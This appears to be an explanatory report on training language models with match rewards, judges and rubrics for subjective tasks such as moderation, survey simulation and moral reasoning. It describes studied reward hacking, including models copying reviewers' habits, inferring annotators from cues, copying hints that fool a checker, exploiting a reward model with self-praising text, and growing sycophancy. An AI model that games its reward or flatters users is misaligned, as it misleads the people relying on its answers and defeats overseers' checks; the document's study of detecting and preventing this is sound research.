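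Readmission is a fact, but Zhou and colleagues also predicted a human judgement, namely whether a conference had accepted a paper. The less common outcome made up 37 per cent of those cases, and balancing made almost no difference.

Balancing the training examples also changes which answer earns the most reward. Suppose 30 per cent of patients with a certain kind of record are readmitted, so "no" is the best prediction. Drawing equally from both outcomes multiplies the odds of readmission by 78/22, or about 3.5. About 60 per cent of such patients in the training examples are then readmitted, and the model learns to answer "yes" for them.

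*The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) provides direct evidence from survey opinions too. A model with 9 billion parameters received a reward equal to the share of respondents in a country who gave the same answer as the model, which again favours the most common answer. Accuracy rose from 38.4 to 47.5 per cent, but the variety of answers collapsed. A reward for exactly matching individual respondents left accuracy at 38.6 per cent. The paper attributes this to similar people giving different answers, which leaves training without a stable direction.

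A match reward also gives a model no reason to admit that it doesn't know. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, counted the factual questions that models left unanswered. DeepSeek-V3 left 480, while DeepSeek-R1, its counterpart trained with RLVR, left 81. R1 was more accurate than V3 on the questions both attempted, but only modestly accurate on those that only R1 attempted. A content moderation model that behaved this way would guess at posts it should pass to a person.

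### Cues to who the annotators were

Labelling projects often assign items to people by language, country or website, so details in the prompt can indicate who chose the label. Suppose two teams each label half of a set of borderline comments, and the strict team calls 70 per cent of its half hateful while the lenient team calls 30 per cent hateful. A model that can't tell which team labelled a comment can match only 50 per cent of the labels. If the country in the prompt reveals the team, the model can match 70 per cent without getting any better at judging comments. Meta's prompts include the account's stated country, which would help a model predict the label in this way if reviewers specialized by country.

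A reward built on opinion labels favors models that use clues about who the annotator was, but the evidence that models do this comes from supervised training, not reinforcement learning. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (2019) found that models did better when given the annotator's identity, and that annotators' writing often revealed who they were. Those annotators wrote text as well as choosing labels, which leaves many more clues than a vote for "hateful" or "not hateful".

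### Learning the annotators' habits

Suppose a website's rules allow comments that quote a slur in order to condemn it, but hurried reviewers overlook this exception and mark 70 per cent of such comments as violations. A model that flags all of them matches 70 per cent of the labels despite misapplying the rule every time, while a model that follows the rule matches only 30 per cent. A reward for matching the labels therefore favours repeating the reviewers' mistake over following the rule.

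*Cascading Biases* (2022) offers indirect evidence from annotators who wrote questions. Those who relied heavily on shortcuts tended to write questions that models could also solve by shortcuts, such as answering without seeing the whole input. The idea that reinforcement learning picks up reviewers' habits from moderation labels is still an inference.

An experiment on arithmetic suggests that consistent errors may do more harm than scattered ones. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) trained a tiny model on 64 multiplication problems, with a checker that accepted one wrong answer to each. They varied how many problems had the same accepted wrong answer. Before training, 12.8 per cent of the rewarded answers were wrong. Training reduced this to 2.5 per cent when the checker accepted a different wrong answer for every problem. When it accepted the same one for all 64, the share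 after training averaged 16 per cent, though individual runs ranged from 2 to 56 per cent. With GRPO, the share rose by 66 percentage points.

This happens because all the problems share the same weights. Rewarding an answer on one problem makes it more likely on all of them, and rejecting it makes it less likely. When Li and colleagues gave every problem its own copy of the model, the pattern disappeared. A habit such as flagging every slur resembles the shared error because it earns the reward on a whole class of comments.

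### When is this hacking?

Whether any of this is reward hacking depends on what the score was meant to measure. If a company wants to forecast its reviewers' rulings, for instance to estimate how many posts they will remove next month, a model that has learned the reviewers' habits will do better than one that follows the written rules. But if the company wants the written rules applied, the model that learned the reviewers' habits has failed.

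| What the model does | Goal: predict the reviewers | Goal: apply the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Flags quoted slurs because reviewers usually do | Success | Failure |
| Infers the reviewing team from the country | Success while the same teams review the same countries | Failure |
| Always answers "no violation" | High accuracy, but no use for finding violations | Failure |
| Gives the right verdict with an invented reason | Success | Failure if anyone relies on the reason |

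Survey simulation belongs in the middle column. If Berdoz and colleagues trained a model on a politician with inconsistent views, a good prediction would reproduce the inconsistency. Moderation usually belongs in the right column, since users expect decisions to follow the published rules. But moderation models are normally tested on agreement with reviewers, which measures prediction. When reviewers depart from the rules, a model can score higher by copying them and moderate worse as a result.

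### Do preference labels teach flattery?

The same ambiguity affects sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users inappropriately. Agreement is appropriate when the user is right. A common explanation for sycophancy is that annotators like agreement, so models trained on their preferences learn to flatter.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore assessed both whether users' claims were valid and how far the answers agreed with them. They used a language model to grade answers from "strong challenge" to "explicit validation". The model's judgement of whether agreement was inappropriate matched that of human experts on about 92 per cent of 398 examples.

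They graded comparisons from HH, Community Alignment and Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two models' answers. The last column, calculated from their results, is the share of preferences a program would match by always choosing the more agreeable answer, or choosing at random when the two are equally agreeable.

| | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Matched by always choosing agreement |
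|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 55.3% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 54.3% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 50.7% |

Agreement alone is thus a weak guide to what people prefer. Much of the preference for agreement also appeared where agreement was appropriate, as with valid factual claims. The datasets differed most on invalid claims about morals and relationships. For these claims, the more agreeable answer's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 23.4 percentage points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH, but was 2.3 points below it in Community Alignment.

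Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that preference data somewhat favours flattery, mostly in certain kinds of conversation. They did not train a model on the labels, so how much sycophancy the labels would cause is unknown. Even a small average preference for flattery can matter under a match reward, because the reward pushes a model with no better information towards the more common choice.

Researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO, using another model's judgements as the reward. They chose 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge favour agreement. After 1,000 steps, models rewarded for expressing these values agreed inappropriately 39.9 per cent of the time, compared with 36.9 per cent for models rewarded for the opposite. The gap had grown from 0.3 points at step 10 and was still growing at step 1,000. Randomly chosen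 values had effects in both directions.

### What the training record can't reveal

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that developers cannot, in general, detect exploitation by watching the rewards and the model's answers during training. Two companies could have identical posts, labels and models, even though every label at one follows the written rules and some labels at the other follow the reviewers' habits instead. Because training uses only the labels, both companies would record the same answers, rewards and probabilities. No analysis of those records could determine which company has labels that depart from the rules.

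In an experiment, a language model with half a billion parameters had to rewrite a string of digits according to given rules. The checker tested only the last two digits. Each prompt also contained a hint in which those two digits were right and the earlier ones wrong, so the model could earn the reward by copying the hint. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4 per cent of the model's answers, but only 2.2 per cent were correct.

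The researchers deliberately made this an extreme case by first teaching the model to copy the hint in some of its answers. In their simpler simulations, the result depended on the share of accepted answers that were wrong at the start. When that share was 10 per cent, training improved accuracy. At 30 per cent, accuracy rose and then fell, and at 50 per cent it fell throughout.

Moya and colleagues then added audits, which reveal whether an accepted answer is correct. Their method lowers the probability of the wrong answers that audits find, and adjusts the update so that this penalty doesn't slow the overall rise in accepted answers. Probability therefore moves from wrong accepted answers to correct ones. Accuracy reached 97.2 per cent when they audited every accepted answer and 95.2 per cent when they audited a quarter.

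### How developers can detect exploitation

The closest equivalent to an audit for opinion labels is a fresh label, though on a contested comment it may only add another opinion. The developer takes a random sample of answers that matched the key and asks careful reviewers to apply the rules again, without seeing the old label or the model's verdict. If 5 per cent of the matches break the rules, a sample of 100 will almost certainly include at least one that does.

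Audits can also focus on recurring mistakes. Li and colleagues compared two ways of correcting a checker, each of which removed the same number of errors. Removing the error that all problems shared left the model 8 percentage points more accurate than removing scattered errors, and 38 points more accurate at a higher learning rate.

Training a model on labels from some annotators and testing it on labels from others can expose habits that belong to individual annotators. *What Gives the Answer Away?* (2020) did this with questions about television clips, leaving out each of ten annotators in turn, and performance fell in nine of the ten cases. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* found signs of annotator bias in two of the three datasets it tested. Both studies used supervised models. The method can't detect a habit that all the annotators share, such as a misreading they picked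 up in the same training course.

Labels from a second population can help detect some habits shared within the first, but the developer must allow for real differences of opinion. Suppose a model matches 92 per cent of the first group's majority labels, and the two groups agree with each other on 85 per cent of comments. If the model's errors are unrelated to the groups' disagreements, it should match the second group about 79 per cent of the time. A score near 79 per cent is therefore not evidence that the model has learned anything peculiar to the first group beyond its opinions. If both groups were applying the same written rules, however, their disagreement on 15 per cent of comments suggests that the labels used as the answer key may be unreliable.

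Simple comparisons can reveal whether a model is answering from the base rate or relying on cues. A developer can compare the model with a program that always gives the most common label. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) tested simulated survey respondents this way and found that they predicted individuals no better than simple statistical baselines did. The developer can also show the model only the account details, without the comment. If the model still matches many more labels than the base rate would, it is using those details as cues. For simulated respondents, *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) proposes that a description of a person should predict the model's answers no better than it predicts real people's answers.

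A reviewer or another model can catch invented reasons by checking each rule an explanation cites against the written rules and each fact it claims against the post. The developer should count errors per claim, because counting them per explanation can make short explanations look more accurate than they are. Suppose long explanations make ten claims and get one wrong, while short ones make a single claim that is wrong 20 per cent of the time. Moving from long to short explanations cuts errors per explanation from 1 to 0.2, but raises the error rate per claim from 10 to 20 per cent.

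A model's explanation may be true and still have played no part in its verdict. To test this, a developer could reverse a rule in the prompt, such as by banning quoted slurs that the original rule allowed. A model that applies the rules should then change its verdict, so if it doesn't, it may have learned reviewers' habits instead. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) looks for shortcuts by measuring how early in its reasoning a model commits to an answer. Early confidence is weaker evidence of a shortcut in moderation, because an obvious threat may need no further reasoning.

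## Do preference comparisons and rubrics make subjective tasks checkable?

A program can compare a survey answer or a moderation verdict with a stored key because each is only a word or two long, but this doesn't work for a eulogy or a piece of advice, since two good ones may hardly share a sentence. Researchers have tried two solutions. One is to ask a model to pick the better of two texts, so that the program has a one-letter answer to match. The other is to break quality down into narrower criteria that a second model can check.

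### Turning a preference into a key

Suppose an annotator reads two replies to the same request and prefers the second. A developer puts the request and both replies, labelled A and B, into one prompt and asks the model which is better. The key is "B", and the model is rewarded for matching it, as in the hateful comment example. Models often favour a reply because of its position, so developers shuffle the order or show each pair in both orders.

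Rewarding a model for predicting which of two texts people prefer trains it to judge texts, but most developers want a model that writes them. They can use the trained judge to reward a separate writing model, or train the writing model itself on A/B questions and hope that the skill carries over to writing.

Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *J1*, trained judges at Meta, but not on human votes. For 17,000 real chatbot prompts, they had a model distort the request and answer the distorted version, which gave them a reply that should be worse than an answer to the real request. For 5,000 mathematics problems, the worse reply was one with a wrong answer. The judge earned a reward of 1 for choosing the other reply. They then tested it on 10,200 human votes from Chatbot Arena and on 12,700 pairs from subjects such as mathematics and code, where a reply's correctness can be checked:

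| Accuracy | Human preferences | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B before training | 56.4% | 54.7% |
| Llama 8B after training | 60.3% | 59.2% |
| Llama 70B before training | 65.9% | 65.7% |
| Llama 70B after training | 66.3% | 72.9% |

The larger judge became much better at recognizing correct answers but hardly any better at predicting human preferences. This is unsurprising, since its training pairs contained deliberate faults rather than differences of taste. There may also have been little room to improve. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and a reward model trained on 237,000 preference pairs all scored between 67 and 69 per cent on the same votes, and no judge can score much higher if voters often disagree with one another.

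The verdicts also depended on the order of the replies. After training, the 8B judge changed its verdict on 37 per cent of the correctness pairs when the replies swapped places. Rewarding it only when it was right in both orders reduced this to 29 per cent.

### Learning to write by choosing

In *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained the model that does the writing. They turned about 20,000 preference pairs from existing collections into A/B questions and dropped those the model already answered correctly more than 85 per cent of the time.

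Training on these questions alone made the model's replies to users very short. The researchers therefore kept a small amount of ordinary RLHF:

objective = average match reward on A/B questions + 0.1 × average reward-model score on ordinary prompts

They compared this with RLHF alone, using the same number of examples and the same computing budget. Across seven tests of chat, creative writing and instruction following, the new method scored an average of 3.29 points higher with a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model and 2.30 points higher with an 8-billion-parameter one. With a model that lacked built-in reasoning, the difference was only 0.50 points.

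Those averages combine tests with very different scales. Nearly half of the 3.29 points comes from one test, AlpacaEval 2.0, where the score rose from 28.8 to 39.4. Most of the tests also use a language model as judge, so they measure another model's preferences. Zhang and colleagues did check that the replies had not simply become longer.

The RLHF baseline was not trained on the 20,000 preference pairs, so the gain could come from the extra data. To test this, the researchers trained the 14-billion-parameter model on the same pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred text more probable relative to the other. The average rose only from 32.7 to 33.8, compared with 40.8 for their method. But the DPO run included no ordinary prompts, so the training data still differed. The experiment suggests that practice at comparing texts can help a model write them. The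 method still needs a learned reward model because its objective includes one.

### A judge for creative writing

In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a judge model on human preferences and then used it to reward a writing model, mostly in Chinese. The judge reads two texts, sets out criteria that suit the task, criticizes both texts and gives each a score from 0 to 10. During its own training, the judge receives a reward of 1 if it gives the higher score to the text that people preferred and −1 if it gives that text the lower score. A lead of less than 2 points gets proportionally less, so a correct lead of 1 point gets 0.5.

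During training, the writer produces a group of texts, one of which is picked at random as a reference. The judge compares every text with the reference, and a text earns 1 if it wins and −1 otherwise. Nobody has expressed a preference about these new texts, so the reward depends entirely on the judge.

On two sets of writing preferences, the judge picked the preferred text only 57.5 and 54.8 per cent of the time, where chance would score 50. An ordinary reward model trained on all 200,000 of the company's preference pairs scored 64.7 and 62.8 per cent. Jia and colleagues had to stop training the judge early, and they used only about 10,000 pairs. They selected these from 30,000 writing pairs, keeping those where the reward model gave the preferred text a high score and a clear lead. This filter would also have removed many close calls, the pairs most likely to divide readers.

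Even so, training with the less accurate judge produced better writing. A separate reward model that tracked human ratings closely scored the responses to 211 user requests. The starting model scored 1.23, the model trained with the ordinary reward model scored 2.83, and the model trained with the judge scored 3.84. The model trained with the ordinary reward model had learned to exploit it. Some of its texts became gibberish, and its passages explaining how well it had met the request were about seven times as long as those from the model trained with the judge.

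The two writers were also trained with different algorithms, so the judge may not explain all of the difference between them. Jia and colleagues asked people to compare a second pair of writers, both of which had started with supervised training. People preferred the writer trained with the judge in 28 cases and the one trained with the reward model in 18, with no difference in 120. A gap of ten could easily be due to chance. The result was much clearer when people compared the writer trained with the judge to the model it started from, preferring the trained writer 47 to 13.

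The method improves writing, but calling its reward "verifiable" is an overstatement, because the reward comes from a model that matches human judgments only slightly more often than chance.

### The Bradley–Terry objection

A preference between two texts is relative, and it may be slight or vary between readers. Feng, He and colleagues (2026) object in *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling* that a match reward treats the preference as a correct answer and discards this structure. They start from the Bradley–Terry model used in RLHF, in which a lead of 0.4 points, for example, implies that about 60 per cent of readers prefer the higher-scoring text.

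Now suppose that six in ten readers do prefer text 1. A judge scores both texts and earns a match reward if the text chosen by a randomly drawn reader has the higher score. The log loss, which developers minimize when they fit a Bradley–Terry model, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the scores imply for the reader's choice:

| Text 1's lead | Implied share preferring text 1 | Average match reward | Average log loss |
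|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| 0.4 | 60% | 0.60 | **0.67** |
| 2 | 88% | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.60 | 2.01 |

The match reward is the same whether the scores imply a near tie or near certainty. The log loss is lowest when the scores imply the readers' actual split.

An ordinary reward model gives a text a single score. If a judge reasons first, the score depends on which line of reasoning it happens to write, and the preference probability becomes a ratio of averages over all the reasoning it might have written. Feng and colleagues show that standard RLVR objectives don't maximize this probability. Their alternative, BTPO, estimates it by sampling:

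1. The judge writes four lines of reasoning about each text.
2. After each one, the program reads the probability that the judge would answer "Yes" to a question such as "Is this response good?" The averages are p₁ for the preferred text and p₂ for the other.
3. The estimated probability of the human preference is p₁ / (p₁ + p₂).
4. Training makes reasoning that leads to "Yes" more likely for the preferred text and less likely for the other. It multiplies the update by p₂ / (p₁ + p₂), the probability the judge gave to the opposite preference.

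With averages of 0.6 and 0.3, the judge gives the recorded preference a probability of 67 per cent, and the update has a weight of 0.33. With 0.9 and 0.1, the weight is only 0.1, so a preference the judge already rates as likely has little effect. The weight also stops the judge from drifting towards certainty. If six of ten votes favour text 1 and the judge gives it a probability of 60 per cent, those six votes each have a weight of 0.4 and the other four each have a weight of 0.6, so the two sides cancel out.

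The table shows how often each trained model picked the preferred text:

| | Helpful and harmless replies | Following instructions | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B: match reward | 64.7% | 52.2% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B: BTPO | 70.4% | 61.4% | 85.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B: ordinary reward model | 69.2% | 58.7% | 77.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B: BTPO without the weight | 59.1% | 58.5% | 62.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B: BTPO | 70.5% | 61.4% | 81.6% |

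The match reward did little better than chance on two of the three tasks, but the fault Feng and colleagues identify can't be the only cause. Whitehouse and colleagues' 8B judge also trained on a match reward, and it chose correctly in 70 per cent of mathematics pairs on a different test. Feng and colleagues gave their models no supervised training first, so badly formatted answers may explain some of the poor scores. They also tested another team's judge that had supervised training before its match reward, but it scored about the same. The comparison with and without the weight is better evidence for their argument because only the weight changed.

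BTPO's lead over the ordinary reward model was largest in mathematics, where taste matters least. On helpful and harmless replies, the lead was 1.3 points on a test of 1,000 pairs, which may be due to chance. These figures measure only how often the judge chose correctly, so they don't show whether it would assign a 60 per cent probability to a reply that 60 per cent of readers prefer.

One limitation of the Bradley–Terry model is that it gives each text a single score for all readers. Suppose a user writes "I'm struggling with a loss", and half of readers strongly prefer a reply that affirms their faith while the other half strongly prefer a secular one. The best fit gives both replies the same score, as it would if no reader had a preference.

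### Rubrics as rewards

A rubric, which Meta used to improve its moderation model's explanations, replaces the single comparison with several smaller questions. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), give each training question its own rubric. A language model writes it with a reference answer as guidance, and assigns every criterion a weight and one of four categories:

- Essential: a critical fact or safety check, without which the answer is invalid.
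- Important: reasoning or completeness that strongly affects quality.
- Optional: style or extra depth.
- Pitfall: a common mistake or omission.

A judge model then applies the rubric to each answer. It can check each criterion separately and add up the weights, or read the whole list and give one score. A match reward is the simplest case, a rubric whose only criterion is "gives the stored answer".

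Gunjal and colleagues' best rubric-based version scored up to 31 per cent higher than a judge without a rubric on HealthBench, a medical test that itself uses rubrics, and up to 7 per cent higher on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. Both figures are relative gains, not percentage points. Results also depended less on the size of the judge when it had a rubric. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, explains that they are appealing because breaking quality into parts makes it possible to check answers for which no direct test exists.

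It is easier to agree on whether a reply mentions a drug's side effects than on whether the reply is good. But human opinion still enters at three points, which the bereaved user's request can illustrate:

- Writing the criteria. Somebody must decide whether "acknowledges the user's faith" belongs on the list, or whether "brings up religion unasked" belongs there as a pitfall. Either choice favours one kind of reply.
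- Weighting them. Suppose sympathy is worth 5 points, practical help 3 and acknowledging faith 1. A religious reply that does all three scores 9/9, and a secular reply that does the first two scores 8/9. One point looks minor. But if a GRPO group contains four of each and they differ in no other way, dividing by the standard deviation gives the religious replies an advantage of +1 and the secular ones −1.
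- Applying them. A judge must decide whether "she's at peace now" acknowledges faith, and another judge might decide differently.

*Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the results of training depend on which judge applies the rubric. The researchers trained the same 4-billion-parameter model five times on the same medical rubrics and changed only the judge. The untrained model scored 0.257 on HealthBench. Training raised this to 0.296 with the least effective judge and 0.339 with the most effective, so about half of the largest gain depended on the choice of judge. Training with several of the judges also led to very long replies. With one of them, 97 per cent of the trained model's replies reached a limit of 4,000 characters, compared with 4 per cent before training.

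When a model writes the rubric and another model applies it, the human opinions are harder to trace. They come from whoever wrote the reference answer and from the data used to train the two models.

### Moral reasoning and the case against diversity

For moral questions, one would expect a good training method to preserve several defensible answers. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?*, tested this with rubrics and concluded that it isn't necessary. They used MoReBench, a collection of dilemmas with rubrics written by human experts. One part contains everyday dilemmas, and the other asks for reasoning within a named ethical theory such as utilitarianism. Each criterion has a positive weight if it describes something a good answer does and a negative weight if it describes a fault:

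reward = (weight of good criteria met / total weight of good criteria) − (weight of faults present / total weight of faults)

If an answer meets criteria worth 6 of 8 points and contains faults worth 1 of 4 points, its score is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. Scores range from −1 to 1.

MoReBench normally uses GPT-5 as its judge, which would cost too much for training. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5 score a varied set of answers and trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters to reproduce the scores. The small judge agreed with GPT-5 87 per cent of the time on everyday dilemmas and 69 per cent on ethical theories. These figures measure how well the small judge copies GPT-5, not how often either model applies the rubrics as the experts would.

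They used this judge to compare FlowRL, which aims for variety, with four methods that maximize reward, including GRPO. FlowRL trains the policy to give each answer a probability proportional to e^(β × reward), where β is a constant. If β is 10, an answer with a reward of 0.9 should be about 2.7 times as likely as one with 0.8, so the policy still produces good answers that fall short of the best. The most successful reward-maximizing method was DAPO, a variant of GRPO that, among other changes, skips prompts on which the sampled answers don't differ in success.

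| Average rubric score | Everyday dilemmas: Qwen | Everyday dilemmas: Llama | Ethical theories: Qwen | Ethical theories: Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| GRPO | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| FlowRL | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| DAPO | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.74 |

In every comparison, DAPO beat FlowRL and FlowRL beat GRPO. The differences among reward-maximizing methods were as large as the difference between the two approaches, so the results may have more to do with how well each algorithm optimizes than with variety. The small judge also appears to have supplied both the rewards and the final scores, in which case some of the improvement could come from exploiting its mistakes.

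Zhang and colleagues plotted 500 high-scoring answers to each of several questions by meaning, and found that answers to moral dilemmas formed one tight cluster while solutions to mathematics problems formed several. They also compared six sampled answers, two from each of three trained models, to a dilemma in which a brand offers a fashion blogger career opportunities in return for praising a poor dress. All six recommended much the same thing, an honest but constructive review and a private conversation with the brand.

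None of this can establish that moral answers need no diversity. The first difficulty is that the average score gives no credit for including opposite conclusions. Suppose a dilemma has two, and a well-argued answer for either scores 0.9. A policy that always defends the first averages 0.9, and so does one that defends each half the time. FlowRL deliberately keeps some answers that score 0.8, which lowers its average, so it could win only by finding better answers during training, as its developers report it does in mathematics and code. Zhang and colleagues' hypothesis was therefore reasonable, but it concerned whether diversity helps a model find high-scoring answers, not whether people are well served by hearing one view.

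The rubrics can't settle that question either. The experts wrote them to allow several defensible resolutions, so they score considerations and trade-offs more than conclusions. If every trained model arrives at the same compromise, that compromise is still only one of the resolutions the rubrics allow.

The map has a similar weakness. A general measure of similarity may place two answers about the blogger close together because both mention followers, careers and honesty, even if one recommends the favourable review and the other forbids it. If the answers all come from similar models, a tight cluster may also reflect those models' habits rather than the range of views that people would defend.

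A better test would record which side each answer takes and compare the proportions with the judgements of people who hold different values. Zhang and colleagues limit their claim to their way of constructing the reward, and acknowledge that researchers haven't settled on a definition of diversity. Their results show that reward-maximizing methods can raise rubric scores for moral reasoning. But a policy could raise its scores while always taking the same side of a given dilemma, just as a match reward makes it always give the majority answer.

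### Dropping answers on which judges disagree

A developer can also use disagreement between judges during training. Liu, Harrington and colleagues propose having two judges rate each answer from 1 to 5. If the ratings are too far apart, the program replaces the answer's reward with the average reward of the other answers in its group. This makes the answer's advantage zero, so the policy learns nothing from it. For the medical questions, the limit was 30 per cent of the scale, or 1.2 points, so an answer rated 4 and 3 would keep its reward but one rated 5 and 2 would not.

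The method also gives more weight to a judge that is more certain of its rating. Suppose one judge is certain of a 4 and the other gives equal probability to 2 and 4. The second judge's average is 3, and it gets half the first judge's weight, so the combined rating is (4 + 0.5 × 3) / 1.5 ≈ 3.7.

| Training reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Best single judge | 0.339 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, plain average | 0.307 |
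| Gemini and DeepSeek, dropping disagreements | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted by confidence | 0.330 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted and dropping disagreements | **0.364** |

Dropping disagreements helped both pairs of judges by 3 to 4 points, but the results seem sensitive to the exact setting. In tests on 1,000 prompts, the score was 0.314 with nothing dropped, 0.273 with 2 per cent of answers dropped, 0.330 with 5 per cent and 0.251 with 14 per cent. Some of this variation is probably chance, since there is no obvious reason why dropping 2 per cent would hurt when dropping 5 per cent helps. On GPQA Diamond, the best version scored 0.412 and the best single judge 0.406, but the difference was not significant over five training runs.

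Filtering out the answers that most divide two model judges makes sense if disagreement means the score is unreliable, as it often does when the models grade a medical answer. On a contested question, the filter would remove the most divisive answers and leave those that neither judge marks down. Liu, Harrington and colleagues warn that it could also discard cases where one judge correctly flags a danger that the other misses. Two models may also agree on a question that divides people, and then the filter has no effect.

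### Giving the judge several people's notes

*PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) builds individual annotators' judgments into the reward. It studies AI agents that look through a user's files and email, then write messages for the user. In one example, an agent must ask a foundation for $12,500 towards a community health fair. GPT-5.5 included the requesting organization's bank balance in its message, which the foundation didn't need.

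The researchers collected 3,516 annotations from 599 people on 1,350 such scenarios. Each annotator read two possible messages, marked whether either disclosed something sensitive or left out something useful, chose the better one and explained why. Two annotators gave the same answer about disclosure 78 per cent of the time.

During training, the policy generates four new messages for a scenario. The judge receives the task, the two original messages, a separate block with every annotator's labels and explanations, and a pair of the new messages. It is instructed to treat the annotators' notes as guidance, not ground truth, since annotators may disagree or miss things. The judge rates its preference from −2 to +2 for each order of the pair, and the program averages the two results. A message's reward is its average margin over the other three, so margins of +2, +1 and −1 give about 0.67.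 Messages less than half as long as the originals lose points, because an empty message would disclose nothing.

The researchers compared this with a reward that looks for forbidden and required phrases, and with a reward model trained on the annotators' labels. The table gives the share of messages that neither disclosed anything sensitive nor left out anything the task needed:

| | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B | Nemotron 4B |
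|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18.9% | 13.3% | 19.1% |
| Phrase matching | 24.1% | 25.7% | 21.9% |
| Reward model trained on labels | 25.8% | 18.4% | 26.1% |
| Judge with annotators' notes | **27.3%** | **28.1%** | **32.6%** |

The judge with notes gave the best result for all three models, though GPT-5.5 reached 63.2 per cent without this training. With Nemotron, the trained reward model prevented disclosures about as well as the judge. But the policy trained with the reward model left out useful information in 62 per cent of messages, compared with 51 per cent for the policy trained with the judge.

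The comparison doesn't isolate the value of keeping annotators separate, because the judge also had the explanations and the labels about omissions. The reward model was trained without these, on averaged preferences and labels about disclosure. Two larger models that also used annotators' notes scored the final messages, and this may favour a policy trained in a similar way.

Notes make judges more consistent with one another. Average kappa among four large models judging disclosure rose from 0.47 without notes to 0.71 with them. On questions of privacy, this could mean that the judges interpret the situation better, or that they all follow the opinions of the same two or three people. The typical training scenario had only two annotators.

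The judge can read that one annotator would mention a colleague's illness to explain a delay and that another would not, but it has to give each pair of messages a single number. Tamber and colleagues acknowledge that a single reward can "smooth over real and legitimate disagreement". They had also removed some of that disagreement beforehand by keeping a pair only if three language models all found a disclosure in at least one message and a majority agreed on which message was better. As a result, the annotators never saw the scenarios that divided the models most.

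## What should "verifiable" mean for a value-laden task?

When a policy labels the six-to-four comment "hateful" and earns a reward of 1, its developer may report a verified answer. That report could make any of three claims:

- The match claim: the output equals the stored label.
- The population claim: the label records what a stated group of people thinks.
- The moral claim: what that group thinks settles whether the comment is hateful.

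A program can check the match claim by comparing two strings, but checking the population claim requires survey methods. Even if the developer chose the ten annotators at random, six "hateful" votes would give a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 31 to 83 per cent for the share of the population that agrees.

Adding annotators can't establish the moral claim, because the majority opinion may be wrong even if it is measured perfectly. Someone has to argue that this group has the authority to decide, or that its judgement is good evidence of what is right.

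### Learning ethics from crowd judgements

Researchers argued about these claims before anyone used opinion labels in RLVR. *Scruples* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2020) collected about 32,000 anecdotes from a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and ask whether they were in the wrong. Commenters supplied 625,000 judgements, which blamed the anecdote's author, the other person, everybody or nobody, or asked for more information. Models had to predict how the judgements divided. *Scruples* calls this descriptive ethics, the study of what people believe is right, as opposed to prescriptive ethics, the study of how they should act.

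They also gave their models a way to distinguish a divided public from the model's own uncertainty, which a single confidence figure like RLCR's can't do. The model assigns each answer a positive number, and together the numbers define a Dirichlet distribution over possible vote shares. The pair (60, 40) puts most of the probability near a 60–40 split. The pair (0.06, 0.04) has the same average but puts most of the probability on near-unanimity for one answer or the other.

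Their best model scored 1.03 on cross-entropy, a measure of prediction error. Giving every verdict the same probability scored 1.61, and they estimated that a forecaster who knew the true vote shares would score 0.74.

*Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) went further with Delphi, an 11-billion-parameter model trained by supervised learning on 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations. Delphi answers that helping a friend is good and helping a friend spread fake news is bad. Jiang and colleagues wrote that it "predicts the correct judgment 92.8% of the time". The later journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), gives the same figure as the share of predictions that match crowdworkers' labels.

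The figure equals the average of two human evaluation scores, 91.2 and 94.3 per cent. In both evaluations, three crowdworkers judged whether each of Delphi's answers was plausible, and the majority decided. People have therefore used the same number to mean plausibility to a few raters, agreement with labels, and moral correctness.

### The dispute over Delphi

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) argue in *A Word on Machine Ethics* that averaging moral judgements is a category error. They contrast it with a contest Francis Galton described in 1907, where the average of many guesses came very close to the weight of an ox. Averaging worked because the ox had a weight that anyone could check. They argue that morality has no such check, and that the average often reflects the majority's prejudices. For example, hostility to Roma people is a majority view in parts of Europe, and a model trained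 on crowd judgements there could inherit it.

Talat and colleagues also argue that ethical views develop through debate. Americans once widely accepted slavery, and that changed because people contested it. A model that turns existing judgements into rules appeals to the majority but gives nobody a way to take part or object, which they call "populism without democracy". Such a model also leaves nobody to hold responsible, because the crowdworkers don't control how their answers are used.

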